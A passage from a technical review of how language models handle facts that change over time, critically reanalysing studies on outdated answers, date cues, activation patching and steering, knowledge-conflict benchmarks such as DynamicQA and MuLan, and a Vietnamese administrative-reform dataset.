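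These results conflict with the near-zero recovery that Elbadry and colleagues found at the subject in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In the two-path study, copying the subject's vector between years clearly shifted the preferred answer in all four models. That study used plain sentences with five completed examples, while Elbadry and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and a chat format. Either difference could change the path. An error in locating the subject within the chat prompt could also explain the conflict.

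The two-path experiments also help explain why steering has to start early. When the researchers estimated a general "year" component from other subjects and added it to the subject's vector, it had at most about a quarter of the effect of the subject's own vector for that year. By the middle layers, the model seems to represent something closer to "South Korea in 2004" than "South Korea" plus "2004". A general vector for 2004 would therefore work better if added before the model combines the year with the subject.

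The path through the subject also works only when the date comes first. In these models, a token's vector can include information only from that token and the ones before it, so in "Who was the president of South Korea in 2004?" the vectors for "South Korea" cannot contain the year. Yet Wallat and colleagues found that the position of the date made little difference to accuracy. Models must therefore have another way to combine a subject with a date that comes after it. Most of these experiments put the date first, so they don't test this other way.

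## When a model knows both answers and gives the older one

A date in the question helps a model choose among the holders it has stored. Hossain and colleagues measured parametric temporal conflict, in which a model favors an older holder by default but the newer one when given a date cue. They tested four base models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They argue that in these cases the newer fact is in the weights but the older one overrides it by default. This is probably true of many of their cases, but the way they selected conflicts guarantees part of the result.

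### The definition and the filter

Let q be an undated question and c a date cue. A model has a conflict on a record if it meets two conditions:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but in the experiments any lead in mean log-probability per token counts, however narrow.

A model could meet both conditions by luck without having learned either name. Hossain and colleagues therefore keep a record for a given model only if the newer name reaches their recovery threshold of −3 (a probability of about 5% per token) when the question includes the date cue.

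For example, Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as UK prime minister in 2019, and a dated question about this change begins "As of 2020, who was". The table gives invented scores for four imaginary models.

| Model | Undated: May / Johnson | Dated: May / Johnson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 / −1.2 | −1.6 / −0.7 | Conflict |
| B | −0.9 / −1.2 | −1.0 / −1.1 | No conflict, May wins both times |
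| C | −4.0 / −4.4 | −4.1 / −3.6 | Fails the filter |
| D | −1.2 / −0.9 | −0.8 / −1.0 | No conflict, the date changes Johnson to May |

Model C meets both conditions, but its score of −3.6 for Johnson is a probability of under 3% per token, so it may be guessing. Model B gives Johnson a probability of about 33% per token and still scores May higher for 2020. It arguably favors the older answer more strongly than model A does, but the definition excludes it.

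### How often the models have a conflict

In the table, the share of conflicts covers only the records that pass the filter, and the last two columns cover all 8,746 records in the benchmark.

| Model | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among them | Older name wins, undated | Newer name wins, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
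| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 54.0% | 50.5% |

The conflict rate is 6.9% to 13.9% with a stricter filter threshold of −2, and 3.1% to 8.7% with a looser one of −4. A stricter filter raises the rate partly because it selects records where the newer name scores well with a date, which also makes the second condition easier to meet.

Without a date, the models tested by Hossain and colleagues favor the older name only slightly more than half the time. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that 81% of their base models' answers were outdated, but those models could name anyone. An office has many past holders and usually one current holder, so outdated answers would be common even without any preference for the past. Hossain and colleagues compare just two names, and many of their records concern mayors of small places, whom the models may not know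 at all.

The last column is more surprising because the models preferred the newer name only about half the time on the dated question, where it is always the right answer. Among the records where a model preferred the older name without a date, adding the date changed that preference in only 5% to 14%, depending on the model. In the others, the newer fact may be missing from the weights, or the date cue may be too weak to elicit it. Either way, most of the outdated preferences in this benchmark are not conflicts by the paper's definition.

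### Flips in the opposite direction

Adding a date may change the preferred name from May to Johnson, but it may also do the reverse, as in imaginary model D. Hossain and colleagues do not report how often the reverse happened, but their totals let us calculate it. Llama preferred the newer name in 46.0% of all records without a date and 50.5% with one, a net gain of 4.5 percentage points. The preference moved from the older name to the newer one in 7.3% of records, so it must have moved the other way in about 2.8%.

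| Model | Older to newer | Newer to older |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 2.8% |

A flip to the older name is a mistake, because the date in the question falls within the newer holder's tenure. Such flips probably happen when the two names have nearly equal scores, so that any change in wording can reverse their order. If these chance flips are equally common in both directions, they would account for about four fifths of the smallest model's flips to the newer name and nearly two fifths of Llama's.

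The shares may be lower among the records that pass the filter. The filter removes 108 of the smallest model's 209 flips to the newer name, but only 46 of Llama's 642. The paper doesn't report how many reverse flips remain after filtering. That count would also need careful interpretation, because the filter requires a good score for the newer name, which favours flips towards it.

Every date cue in the benchmark names a year from the newer holder's tenure, so asking about the older holder's years would be a useful control. A model that answers "May" for 2018 and "Johnson" for 2020 has connected the names with the dates. If it answers "Johnson" for both years, the phrase "As of" or the change from "is" to "was" may have altered its preference regardless of the year.

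### Restoring the newer name with a date prefix

Hossain and colleagues then put a short date before the undated question, as in "In 2020: Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?" With the date added, the smallest model gave the newer name in 61% of conflicts, and the other three did so in 78% to 81%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models know the newer fact.

But they had selected these conflicts because another date cue, "As of 2020", had already made the newer name win, so repeating that cue would have restored the newer name in 100% of cases. The 61–81% therefore measures how often the result holds when the cue is worded differently. It held for most conflicts, so accidents of wording are unlikely to explain all of them. In the other 19–39%, the older name won again, which shows that those results depended on the cue's wording.

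The researchers also tried an instruction without a year, "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact". With this instruction, the smallest model switched to the newer name in 42% of conflicts, but the others did so in only 15% to 28%. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so this weak effect may not apply to chatbots.

### What the models write

The results so far compare the scores of two names that the researchers supplied. In a further test, each model answered questions about 32 to 87 conflicts, writing up to 25 tokens per answer. The table shows how often the answers named the older holder and how often they named the newer one.

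| Model | Undated: older / newer | With date prefix: older / newer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% / 3% | 9% / 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% / 21% | 26% / 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% / 0% | 11% / 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% / 5% | 2% / 1% |

By definition, the older name has the higher score in every undated case, but no model wrote it more than 10% of the time. Qwen 7B wrote the newer name twice as often as the older one. Adding a date prefix should have helped the newer name, but Qwen 7B then wrote the older name more often.

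Most of the other answers either described the role or named someone else. For example, one model wrote, "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Hossain and colleagues argue that base models often continue a question this way, so their free answers do not invalidate the scores. This is reasonable for answers that only describe the role, because they leave open whom the model would name. However, between 25% and 56% of the undated answers named a person or thing that was neither of the two scored options.

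A few solved examples in the prompt would test the scores more fairly, because they encourage a base model to reply with a name. Zhao and colleagues prompted Llama 2 this way, and adding the target year raised its score for that year. Until someone repeats the conflict test with such prompts, the conflict rates measure a model's preference between two names, not how often users would read an outdated answer.

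### Which layers change the preference

To find where the date affects the choice, the researchers patched the last token's vector from the dated run into the undated one. They also steered the models with the average difference between the dated and undated vectors, using random vectors as a control. The table shows the share of conflicts in which the models then chose the newer name. Layers count from 0, so the last layer is 27 in the Qwen models and 31 in the other two.

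| Model | Best layer to patch | Patching | Steering at that layer | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23 | 72.3% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 | 85.1% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 82.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 81.6% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

In every model, patching had almost no effect in the first half of the layers, then worked nearly equally well across a range of later layers that ended at the last one. In Mistral, this range is layers 18 to 31. Hossain and colleagues describe the preference for the older name as localised in these upper layers.

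A simpler explanation is that information about the date reaches the end of the question at about that depth, so the copied vector carries the date's effect. Patching between any two questions with different answers might give a similar curve. Llama's best layer is the last one, so its result is weak evidence of how the model chose its answer.

The calculated steering direction clearly beats the random vectors in both Qwen models, but by only 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. The random vectors also flip at least 17% of the conflicts in each model, which is further evidence that many conflicts are near ties.

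For this comparison, the researchers calculated the direction from some of the same conflicts they tested it on. When they used separate offices to calculate and test it, steering still changed 32% to 54% of conflicts, so overfitting does not explain the effect. Steering also changed the preferred name in 15% to 22% of control records without a conflict.

The researchers also calculated a direction without any dated questions, by subtracting the average vector for conflicts from the average for questions where the model already preferred the newer name. This direction did about as well as the other, with no statistically significant differences in recovery. Steering can therefore shift the preference, but the result does not show that the direction represents time.

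### Why the best layer to patch is not the best layer to steer

In the tests on separate offices, steering at a very early layer worked at least as well as steering at the layer where patching worked best.

| Model | Early layer | Patching at early layer | Steering at early layer | Steering at best patching layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2 | 9% | 59.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 5% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
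| Mistral 7B | 3 | 1% | 45.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant only for Mistral, but the contrast with patching is large in all four models because the two methods insert different things. At layer 3, the vector at the question mark has received hardly any information from the rest of the question, so copying it from the dated run transfers almost nothing about the date.

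The steering vector comes from the upper layers, where the date has already had its effect. Adding it at layer 3 puts that result into the residual stream early, so every later layer can respond to it. Patching therefore works best at the layer where the model's own vector contains enough information to change the answer, while steering works best where the rest of the network responds most strongly to an artificially added vector.

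The steering vector's size may also matter. Residual-stream vectors usually grow from layer to layer, so a vector calculated near the top can be much larger than the activations at layer 3. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which studies steering on other tasks, reports that effective steering vectors were much larger than the models' natural activation changes. Steering at natural size had almost no effect. In one of its two models, a vector for an unrelated task had a larger effect (0.665) than the vector for the intended task (0.544).

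Hossain and colleagues tested random vectors only at the best patching layer, so some of the success at layers 2 and 3 could come from a large disturbance that reverses near ties between answers. Repeating the random-vector test at those two layers would show how much of the success this explains.

### Which offices and which models

Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% of records, compared with 2.4% to 7.3% for the whole benchmark. The benchmark includes only 183 changes of head of state, so the highest rate represents about 43 conflicts. These rates were calculated without the filter. A model must know both names to have a genuine conflict, and it is more likely to know two successive presidents than two successive mayors.

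Hossain and colleagues also state that politics had the highest rate in every model, followed by business and then sport, but their figures show this order only for the two Qwen models. Sport had the highest rate in both Mistral and Llama. Llama's rates were 7.6% for sport, 7.3% for business and 7.2% for politics.

In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021. The rate for 2022 to 2024 stayed substantial only in Llama, whose training data probably runs later. This pattern makes sense if a conflict requires training text that mentions the newer holder but still mentions the older one much more often. Someone who took over in 2011 has had years to accumulate mentions, while the model may not know about someone who took over in 2024 at all.

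The four models rarely had conflicts on the same facts. At least one of them had a conflict on 1,287 records, but all four had a conflict on only six. Chance alone would have produced almost no such records, so the overlap is small but real. Whether a conflict occurs apparently depends much more on the model than on the office.

Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues suggest that similar training dates matter more than similar architecture, because the Qwen models are built alike. But Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts to share. If conflicts fell on records at random, Mistral's 524 and Llama's 642 would overlap by

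524 × 642 / 8,734 ≈ 39

where 8,734 is the number of records that all four models have in common. The expected overlap for the Qwen models, with 209 and 318 conflicts, is about 8. Both observed overlaps are therefore about five times what chance would give, and the larger number is weak evidence that training dates matter more.

### Planting two answers in a model

Nobody knows exactly which texts about each office these four models were trained on. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) avoided this problem by planting the conflicting facts themselves. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the "University of Ukopnwm" in one biography and the "University of Ohfgrgr" in the other.

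The researchers further trained four language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on these texts. They also trained a clean copy of each model on the first biographies alone. Comparing the two copies isolates the effect of the contradiction, which is impossible with ordinary office holders.

The researchers traced the choice through the network with the logit lens, which turns the residual-stream vector at each layer into next-token probabilities. They measured the entropy of these probabilities, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean copy but rose towards 1 in the conflicted one. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

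Pham and colleagues next copied the output of one layer's attention heads from the clean model into the conflicted one. At the best layer, this changed the answer from the second biography to the first in 21–67% of cases. They repeated the experiment with real subjects from the DynamicQA dataset, and the success rate fell to 14–43%. They had planted these contradictions too, by replacing facts in some texts, but the subjects had probably already appeared in the models' pretraining data. The best layers were near the end of the model for both kinds of conflict.

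Choosing individual heads worked better. The researchers found the 30 heads that contributed most to the first answer and made their outputs five times stronger. This produced the first answer in 84% to 99% of the invented cases and 48% to 78% of the real ones. The important heads varied from case to case, and using a fixed set of heads that were important in at least half the cases worked much less well.

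Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer, without any dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts. This account would also fit office holders, with a date cue strengthening the signal for the newer name, perhaps through attention heads like those that carry a year to the answer. The planted biographies do not test the effect of a date cue, because neither version is older and the questions include no date that could decide between them.

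### Does the more frequent answer win?

Hossain and colleagues suspect that older holders win because they appear more often in the training text. May was prime minister for three years, for instance, so the training text of a model trained shortly after Johnson replaced her would have included far more about her in that role. But the researchers did not count mentions of any holder. They call their comparison of models only an indirect test, and those models differ in size, family and training data.

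The results from the planted biographies are consistent with the frequency explanation. Each conflicted person has one biography for each answer, and the models gave the second biography's answer for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people. In GPT-2 XL, the average difference in probability between the two answers was close to zero. So neither version has a general advantage when both appear equally often in similar text. But any explanation would predict an even split when the two versions are alike, and the researchers did not try unequal numbers of biographies.

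Counts from real training data support the same conclusion. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge, counted mentions of medical studies by year in the public training data of the OLMo model. It suggests that frequent mentions can make a model encode outdated knowledge more strongly. The evidence is only correlational, because widely mentioned studies may differ from others in many ways.

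Frequency is probably not the only cause. *Formality is Favored* (2024) used conflicting biographies written in different styles and, according to Pham and colleagues, found that models favour facts from formal text with few spelling mistakes. An encyclopedia article could therefore affect a model more than several forum posts, and the model could give an answer that isn't the one mentioned most often.

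The near-even result for undated questions also limits how much frequency can explain, at least if older holders are mentioned more often. That may not be true for every record, since a mayor who took office in 2012 and served for ten years could easily have more coverage than a predecessor who served for one. Hossain and colleagues have each holder's dates, so they could check whether conflicts are more common when the older holder served much longer.

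Researchers could test whether models give the older answer because it appears more often in their training data. They could invent offices with two dated holders and train copies of one model on texts that mention the older holder equally often, three times as often or nine times as often as the newer one. If frequency is the cause, copies trained at higher ratios should give the older name more often when a question has no date. Questions that specify a date in the newer holder's term would show whether the model had still learned the newer name.

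### Why one detector failed and the other succeeded

A system that could recognise a conflict could add a date or search the web before answering. Hossain and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from an undated question whether a model would have a conflict. On offices absent from the probes' training data, the AUROC was 0.47 for the smallest model, no better than guessing, and 0.57 to 0.66 for the others. At the main threshold, Mistral's probe flagged 146 questions, of which only 16 were conflicts, and missed another 55 conflicts. Steering the models only on flagged questions corrected 3% to 8% of conflicts.

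The drift probe of Elbadry and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. Both studies include versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so model size and family cannot explain the gap. The number of positive examples does not explain it either. Qwen 2.5 7B had 318 conflicts in one study, where the AUROC was 0.57, and at most 316 drifted questions in the other, where it was 0.85.

| | Drift probe | Conflict detector |
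|---|---|---|
| Property to predict | The holder changed after the cutoff | A date reverses the model's preference between two names |
| Question | Includes a year | Has no date |
| Position of the activations | First token of the answer | Last token of the question |
| Layer | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching |
| Models | Instruction-tuned | Base |

The most important difference is probably in what the probes predict. A probe may predict drift partly from how often offices of that kind change hands, but a conflict depends on small differences between four scores from one model. A new wording or a random vector reverses many conflicts, so some of the labels are close to arbitrary, and detectors can't predict arbitrary labels.

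A probe's results also depend on which token's vector it reads. At the first token of the answer, it can use information about the name, but at the end of the question, a base model is often about to write something like "is the President", so the vector there may contain little about any particular person.

The two probes also detect almost opposite situations. A genuine conflict requires the newer name to be in the weights, so the change must normally have happened before the cutoff. Drift means it happened afterwards, and the drift probe correctly gives low scores to outdated answers about facts that have not changed since the cutoff. A system that searched the web only when the drift probe gave a high score would therefore miss many cases where the model had stored the newer answer but gave the older one.

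Running both tests on one instruction-tuned model would separate these explanations. Researchers could train one probe on drift labels and another on conflict labels, using the same questions and the activations at the first answer token. If only the conflict probe failed, the position of the activations and the type of model could not explain the difference.

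## When the prompt contradicts what the model has stored

A date cue can only bring out a newer answer that the model has already stored. If the change happened after training, the newer answer has to come from the prompt, usually from a document that a search system has added. The model then has to follow that document instead of its stored knowledge.

Two studies from 2024 disagree about whether models follow a contradicting prompt more readily when the fact is one that changes. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, in *DYNAMICQA*, found that a contradicting passage had less effect on changeable facts than on fixed ones. Fierro and colleagues, who built the MuLan dataset of changeable and fixed facts, found that models replaced changeable facts more easily.

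### Measuring the shift in a model's answers

DynamicQA pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The researchers also made a second version of each passage, replacing the answer with a similar name. For example, a passage about *The Shining* might credit the screenplay to another director instead of Stanley Kubrick.

Their main measure, the coherent persuasion score, compares a model's answers with and without the passage. The model answers the question ten times in each condition, and a second model groups answers that have the same meaning. The researchers then average the next-token probabilities within each group and compare every group from one condition with every group from the other:

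CP = (1 / RU) Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

Here R is the number of groups without the passage, U is the number with it, and pᵣ and pᵤ are the groups' average probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

Suppose there is one group in each condition and only two possible names. The model gives Kubrick 80% and the replacement 20% without the passage, and 10% and 90% with it. The score is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the model had started at 50% for each name and ended at the same 10% and 90%, the score would be about 0.51. A low score can therefore mean that the passage had little effect on the model's answer or that the model did not strongly favour either name to begin with. The score also rises if the passage shifts probability to a third answer.

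Marjanović and colleagues also counted how often models adopted the passage's answer. They call a case "persuaded" if the model gives that answer only when shown the passage.

| Model | Score, static | Score, temporal | Persuaded, static | Persuaded, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.87 | 6.59 | 78% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.86 | 5.63 | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 4.16 | 3.96 | 61% | 45% |

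The scores differ by only about 4% to 5%, but the shares of persuaded cases differ by 17 to 19 percentage points. Marjanović and colleagues attribute the resistance to conflict within the model's stored knowledge. They argue that if the training text contained several answers to a question, a passage has to override more than one of them.

Their data give this explanation mixed support. The persuasion score fell as the number of recorded edits to a fact rose (correlation of −0.27), but it had no correlation (0.003) with semantic entropy, which should be high when stored answers compete. Before seeing any passage, the model also assigned lower probabilities to the replacement names for temporal facts, so some of the resistance could come from less plausible replacements.

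### Replacing a memorised answer

Fierro and colleagues used a simpler test. For each model, they selected facts that it answered correctly and with high confidence. They then gave it a prompt of the form "Imagine that [altered fact]. Then, [query]", wording the fact and the query differently. They counted an update as successful if the model's answer exactly matched the new name.

The new name was a randomly chosen answer to another question of the same kind. For example, a prompt might ask the model to imagine that Angela Merkel heads the British government and then to complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". The test therefore used a real successor only by chance.

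| Model, about 7 billion parameters | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 71.8% | 65.0% | 58.8% |
| Alpaca | 73.4% | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Llama 2 | 56.6% | 65.4% | 72.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 39.7% | 39.3% | 52.6% |
| Falcon | 44.9% | 38.2% | 61.0% |
| Falcon Instruct | 30.2% | 33.1% | 52.8% |

Four of the six models replaced mutable facts most often, but the first LLaMA replaced them least often. Alpaca, its instruction-tuned version, did about equally well on mutable facts and on fixed facts with several answers.

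Fierro and colleagues checked whether the difference came from how well known the subjects were. Among the best-known subjects, most models still replaced mutable facts more often than fixed ones, with exceptions. In one of the three groups they report, Llama 2 replaced 82% of fixed facts that have several answers and 62% of mutable facts. Among less-known subjects, there was no clear pattern.

Weaker memory of mutable facts may explain part of the result. Models are less confident about these facts on average, so even among facts that pass a confidence threshold, the mutable ones may be closer to it. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that the type of answer could matter too. Many mutable facts have people as answers, and a model may replace one person's name with another more readily than it would give a new capital for France.

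An "Imagine that" prompt also differs from a correction. A model can answer according to the supposition without treating it as true, and a model that answers "Starmer" to the Merkel prompt has failed to follow the instruction, regardless of what it has stored. With a news report, the model has to decide whether the new statement is true.

### Each method on the other's data

In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) at the universities of Glasgow and Strathclyde tested whether the measures or the datasets caused the disagreement. They first repeated both studies with their original data and confirmed the main result of each, but they left out LLaMA and Alpaca and so did not retest MuLan's exception.

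They then ran each test on the other dataset. To use the persuasion score on MuLan, they turned its sentences into questions and had Llama 3.3 70B write a Wikipedia-style passage for each fact. They kept only the passages that a second model judged to support the fact, and replaced the answer in each with a similar name, as in DynamicQA. To use MuLan's test on DynamicQA, they turned the questions into sentences for the model to complete.

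The persuasion scores changed direction with the data. For MuLan, the table compares mutable facts with fixed facts that have one answer.

| Model | DynamicQA, static | DynamicQA, temporal | MuLan, fixed | MuLan, mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.86 | 6.61 | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| Mistral Instruct | 5.84 | 5.66 | 4.31 | 5.94 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 3.94 | 3.38 | 4.39 | 4.90 |

The share of successful updates mostly did the same.

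| Model | DynamicQA, static | DynamicQA, temporal | MuLan, fixed | MuLan, mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55.1% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 44.3% | 26.6% | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| Falcon | 39.4% | 26.9% | 35.3% | 65.4% |
| Falcon Instruct | 53.1% | 19.9% | 29.8% | 55.4% |

The two tables contain 14 comparisons of how easily a prompt changes a model's answers about changeable and fixed facts. In 13 of them, the direction of the difference depends on the dataset, whichever measure the researchers used. The exception is the base version of Llama 2 on DynamicQA, where the two rates are almost equal. The choice of dataset therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement on this question. Dey and colleagues describe the DynamicQA results as mixed, but partly because of a separate result on accuracy, where only two of the four models in the second table did worse on temporal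 facts than on static ones.

### An error in the accuracy code

Dey and colleagues also found an error in the code released with DynamicQA. When a model answered without a passage, the program compared its answer with both the correct name and the replacement, then averaged the two results. The model had not seen the replacement, so its answer almost never matched it.

Correcting the error raised Llama 2's accuracy when the prompt contained no passage from 13.1% to 23.0% for static facts and from 10.4% to 17.7% for temporal ones. All three models were still more accurate on static facts than on temporal ones, and the error did not affect the persuasion scores.

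The corrected figures also show that DynamicQA rarely contradicts correct stored knowledge. Half its cases use the altered passage, and Llama 2 had stored the right answer to about a fifth of the questions, so an altered passage contradicted a correct answer in only about one case in ten. Many of the persuaded cases must be ones where the model had not stored the answer and took it from the passage. This weakness cannot fully explain the disagreement, because MuLan's test uses only facts that the model has memorised, and three of the four models still replaced DynamicQA's temporal facts less often.

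### What DynamicQA counts as temporal

The more serious problem is how DynamicQA identifies facts that change over time. MuLan labels whole relations as mutable or fixed, but DynamicQA uses the same 16 relations for its static and temporal facts and classifies a fact as temporal if Wikidata records more than one edit to it.

An edit can correct a mistake, add a synonym or distinguish two people with the same name. One of DynamicQA's relations is the director of a film, which normally doesn't change after release. Kubrick and Diane Johnson wrote the screenplay of *The Shining*, and an editor who added a missing name would raise the edit count although nothing in the world had changed. According to Dey and colleagues, 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts (55%) have an edit count of two, the lowest that qualifies.

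The models' confidence also suggests that DynamicQA and MuLan contain different kinds of fact. All four models that Dey and colleagues tested on DynamicQA were slightly more confident about temporal facts than about static ones, the reverse of the pattern on MuLan.

Many of DynamicQA's temporal facts may be fixed facts with several answers. MuLan puts such facts in a separate class, and when models were given passages, the results for that class were much like those for DynamicQA's temporal class. Llama 2 adopted the passage's answer for 56% of MuLan's fixed facts with several answers, compared with 70% of fixed facts with one answer and 80% of mutable facts. For Qwen2, the shares were 54%, 64% and 69%. If this explanation is right, the two datasets agree more than their labels suggest. It does not explain every result, because with "Imagine that" prompts, Llama 2 Chat replaced its stored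 answer about as often for fixed facts with several answers as for those with one.

The passages may also differ in quality. Given a passage, Llama 2 answered 85% of DynamicQA's static questions correctly but only 66% of its temporal ones. On MuLan, with passages written to support each fact, the figures were 98% and 94%. A Wikipedia extract that only mentions a name may not make clear that the name answers the question.

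### Model size

Both original studies used models with about 7 billion parameters. Dey and colleagues repeated them with three sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows the share of successful updates on MuLan.

| Model | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 69.4% | 46.2% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.7% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.8% | 32.1% | 43.7% |

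Dey and colleagues find that mutable facts are easier to replace in the 4B model. They conclude that these facts are harder to replace in the 1B and 12B models, but the gaps there are only 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points and are better described as ties. At every size, mutable facts are also easier to replace than fixed facts with several answers. The advantage for mutable facts reported in MuLan can therefore disappear, but these results don't show that it reverses or that model size is the cause.

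DynamicQA's result was steadier. For all three sizes, passages persuaded the model less often on temporal facts, by 15 to 18 points.

### How much of the dispute is settled

The Glasgow study makes it unlikely that the original disagreement came from differences between the two measures. It also gives good reason to prefer MuLan's definition of a changeable fact, and on MuLan's data most of the 7-billion-parameter models replace changeable facts more easily. It does not show that this holds for real updates, because both datasets insert names that were never the new answer. A passage naming Burnham as prime minister is more plausible than one naming Merkel, so a model might be more likely to answer from it.

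An experiment with planted conflicts casts doubt on DynamicQA's explanation that a passage is less effective when the model has stored competing answers. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on original facts mixed with contradictory ones. When a third of the training data was contradictory, the share of original answers fell by about 40% in two models. Yet when the researchers put the original evidence in the prompt, the models chose the original answer as often as before, no matter how much contradictory data they had trained on.

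This is only partial evidence against DynamicQA. The passage supported an answer the model had already stored, whereas DynamicQA's altered passages introduce a new one. The questions were also multiple choice, and the temporal contradictions were made-up claims about the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035.

Contradictions like these may be less common in practice than in experiments. Augenstein, who also co-wrote DynamicQA, reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025) that a later study of real retrieved text found that such conflicts were rare and that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject the context they are given. However, that study concerned checking claims, and old and new documents are probably most likely to disagree about a fact that has just changed.

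### A reform that changed thousands of addresses

Phan and Nguyen used a real event, Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, instead of invented replacements. The reform merged 52 of the 63 provinces into 23 new ones and left the other 11 unchanged. It also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321. Official tables list the old and new units, so the correct answers do not depend on judgment.

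The ViAdminShift dataset contains 7,995 questions in Vietnamese. Ward-level questions fall into four groups, according to whether the province changed and whether the ward changed. Where neither changed, a model should give the same answer as before, so these questions act as controls. A model that assumed every address had changed would do well on questions about merged provinces but fail the controls.

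Models first answered questions without any documents. A model counted as knowing the reform if it named the right new province for at least half of a set of merged wards when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold, but most of them rarely gave only the new province when the question had no date.

Adding "as of" and a month after the reform greatly reduced the share of answers that gave only the old province, to at most 19% for 18 of the 20 models. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 54%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at 62%. Mentioning the reform itself helped some models more, but it also hinted at the answer. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass the knowledge test, went from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned a reorganisation, probably by guessing which neighbour a province had joined.

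With either cue, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly assigned some unchanged wards to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. In a test with only changed facts, the date cue would have looked like a pure improvement.

### Where the prompt gives the date

The position of the date also mattered. Phan and Nguyen asked about 80 merged wards without naming the province, and compared putting the date in the system prompt with putting it in the question.

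With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Putting "as of" and the date in the question instead lowered that share by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. For Tencent's HY4 it fell by only 8 points, a drop too small to be reliable. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

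Giving the models a tool that looks up the date did not solve the problem. Without reasoning, five of six models never used it. Perhaps these models treat a date in the system prompt as background and a date in the question as part of what the user wants to know. Similarly, Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a year in the system prompt changed the year a model stated but not the tenses it used.

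Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons only after seeing earlier results and ran most of them just once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Old and new passages together

Phan and Nguyen also gave seven small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, prompts containing passages about the reform that contradicted what the models had stored. Without any passage, the models correctly answered at most 1% of questions where both the province and the ward had changed, and 88–95% of their answers to these questions matched the old map.

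When the prompt contained only a new passage, the small models answered 71–98% of questions correctly, so a real update usually overrode the stored answer. The models had more trouble when the prompt also contained a passage from before the reform. Some passages came from Wikipedia, and others from templates that Phan and Nguyen filled in from the official tables. The table shows the share of outdated answers.

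| Passages in the prompt | Seven small models | Five models that knew the reform |
|---|---|---|
| New only | 2–19% | 0–0.8% |
| Old and new, from the same kind of source | 14–30% | 0–5% |
| Old from a template, new from Wikipedia | 32–62% | 1–16% |

The last row covers a separate set of 220 questions, on which some small models often erred even with the new passage alone (1–34% outdated). Still, the results suggest that a passage's style affects which passage a model follows. A template states the old answer plainly, while a Wikipedia extract may mention the new one among many other details.

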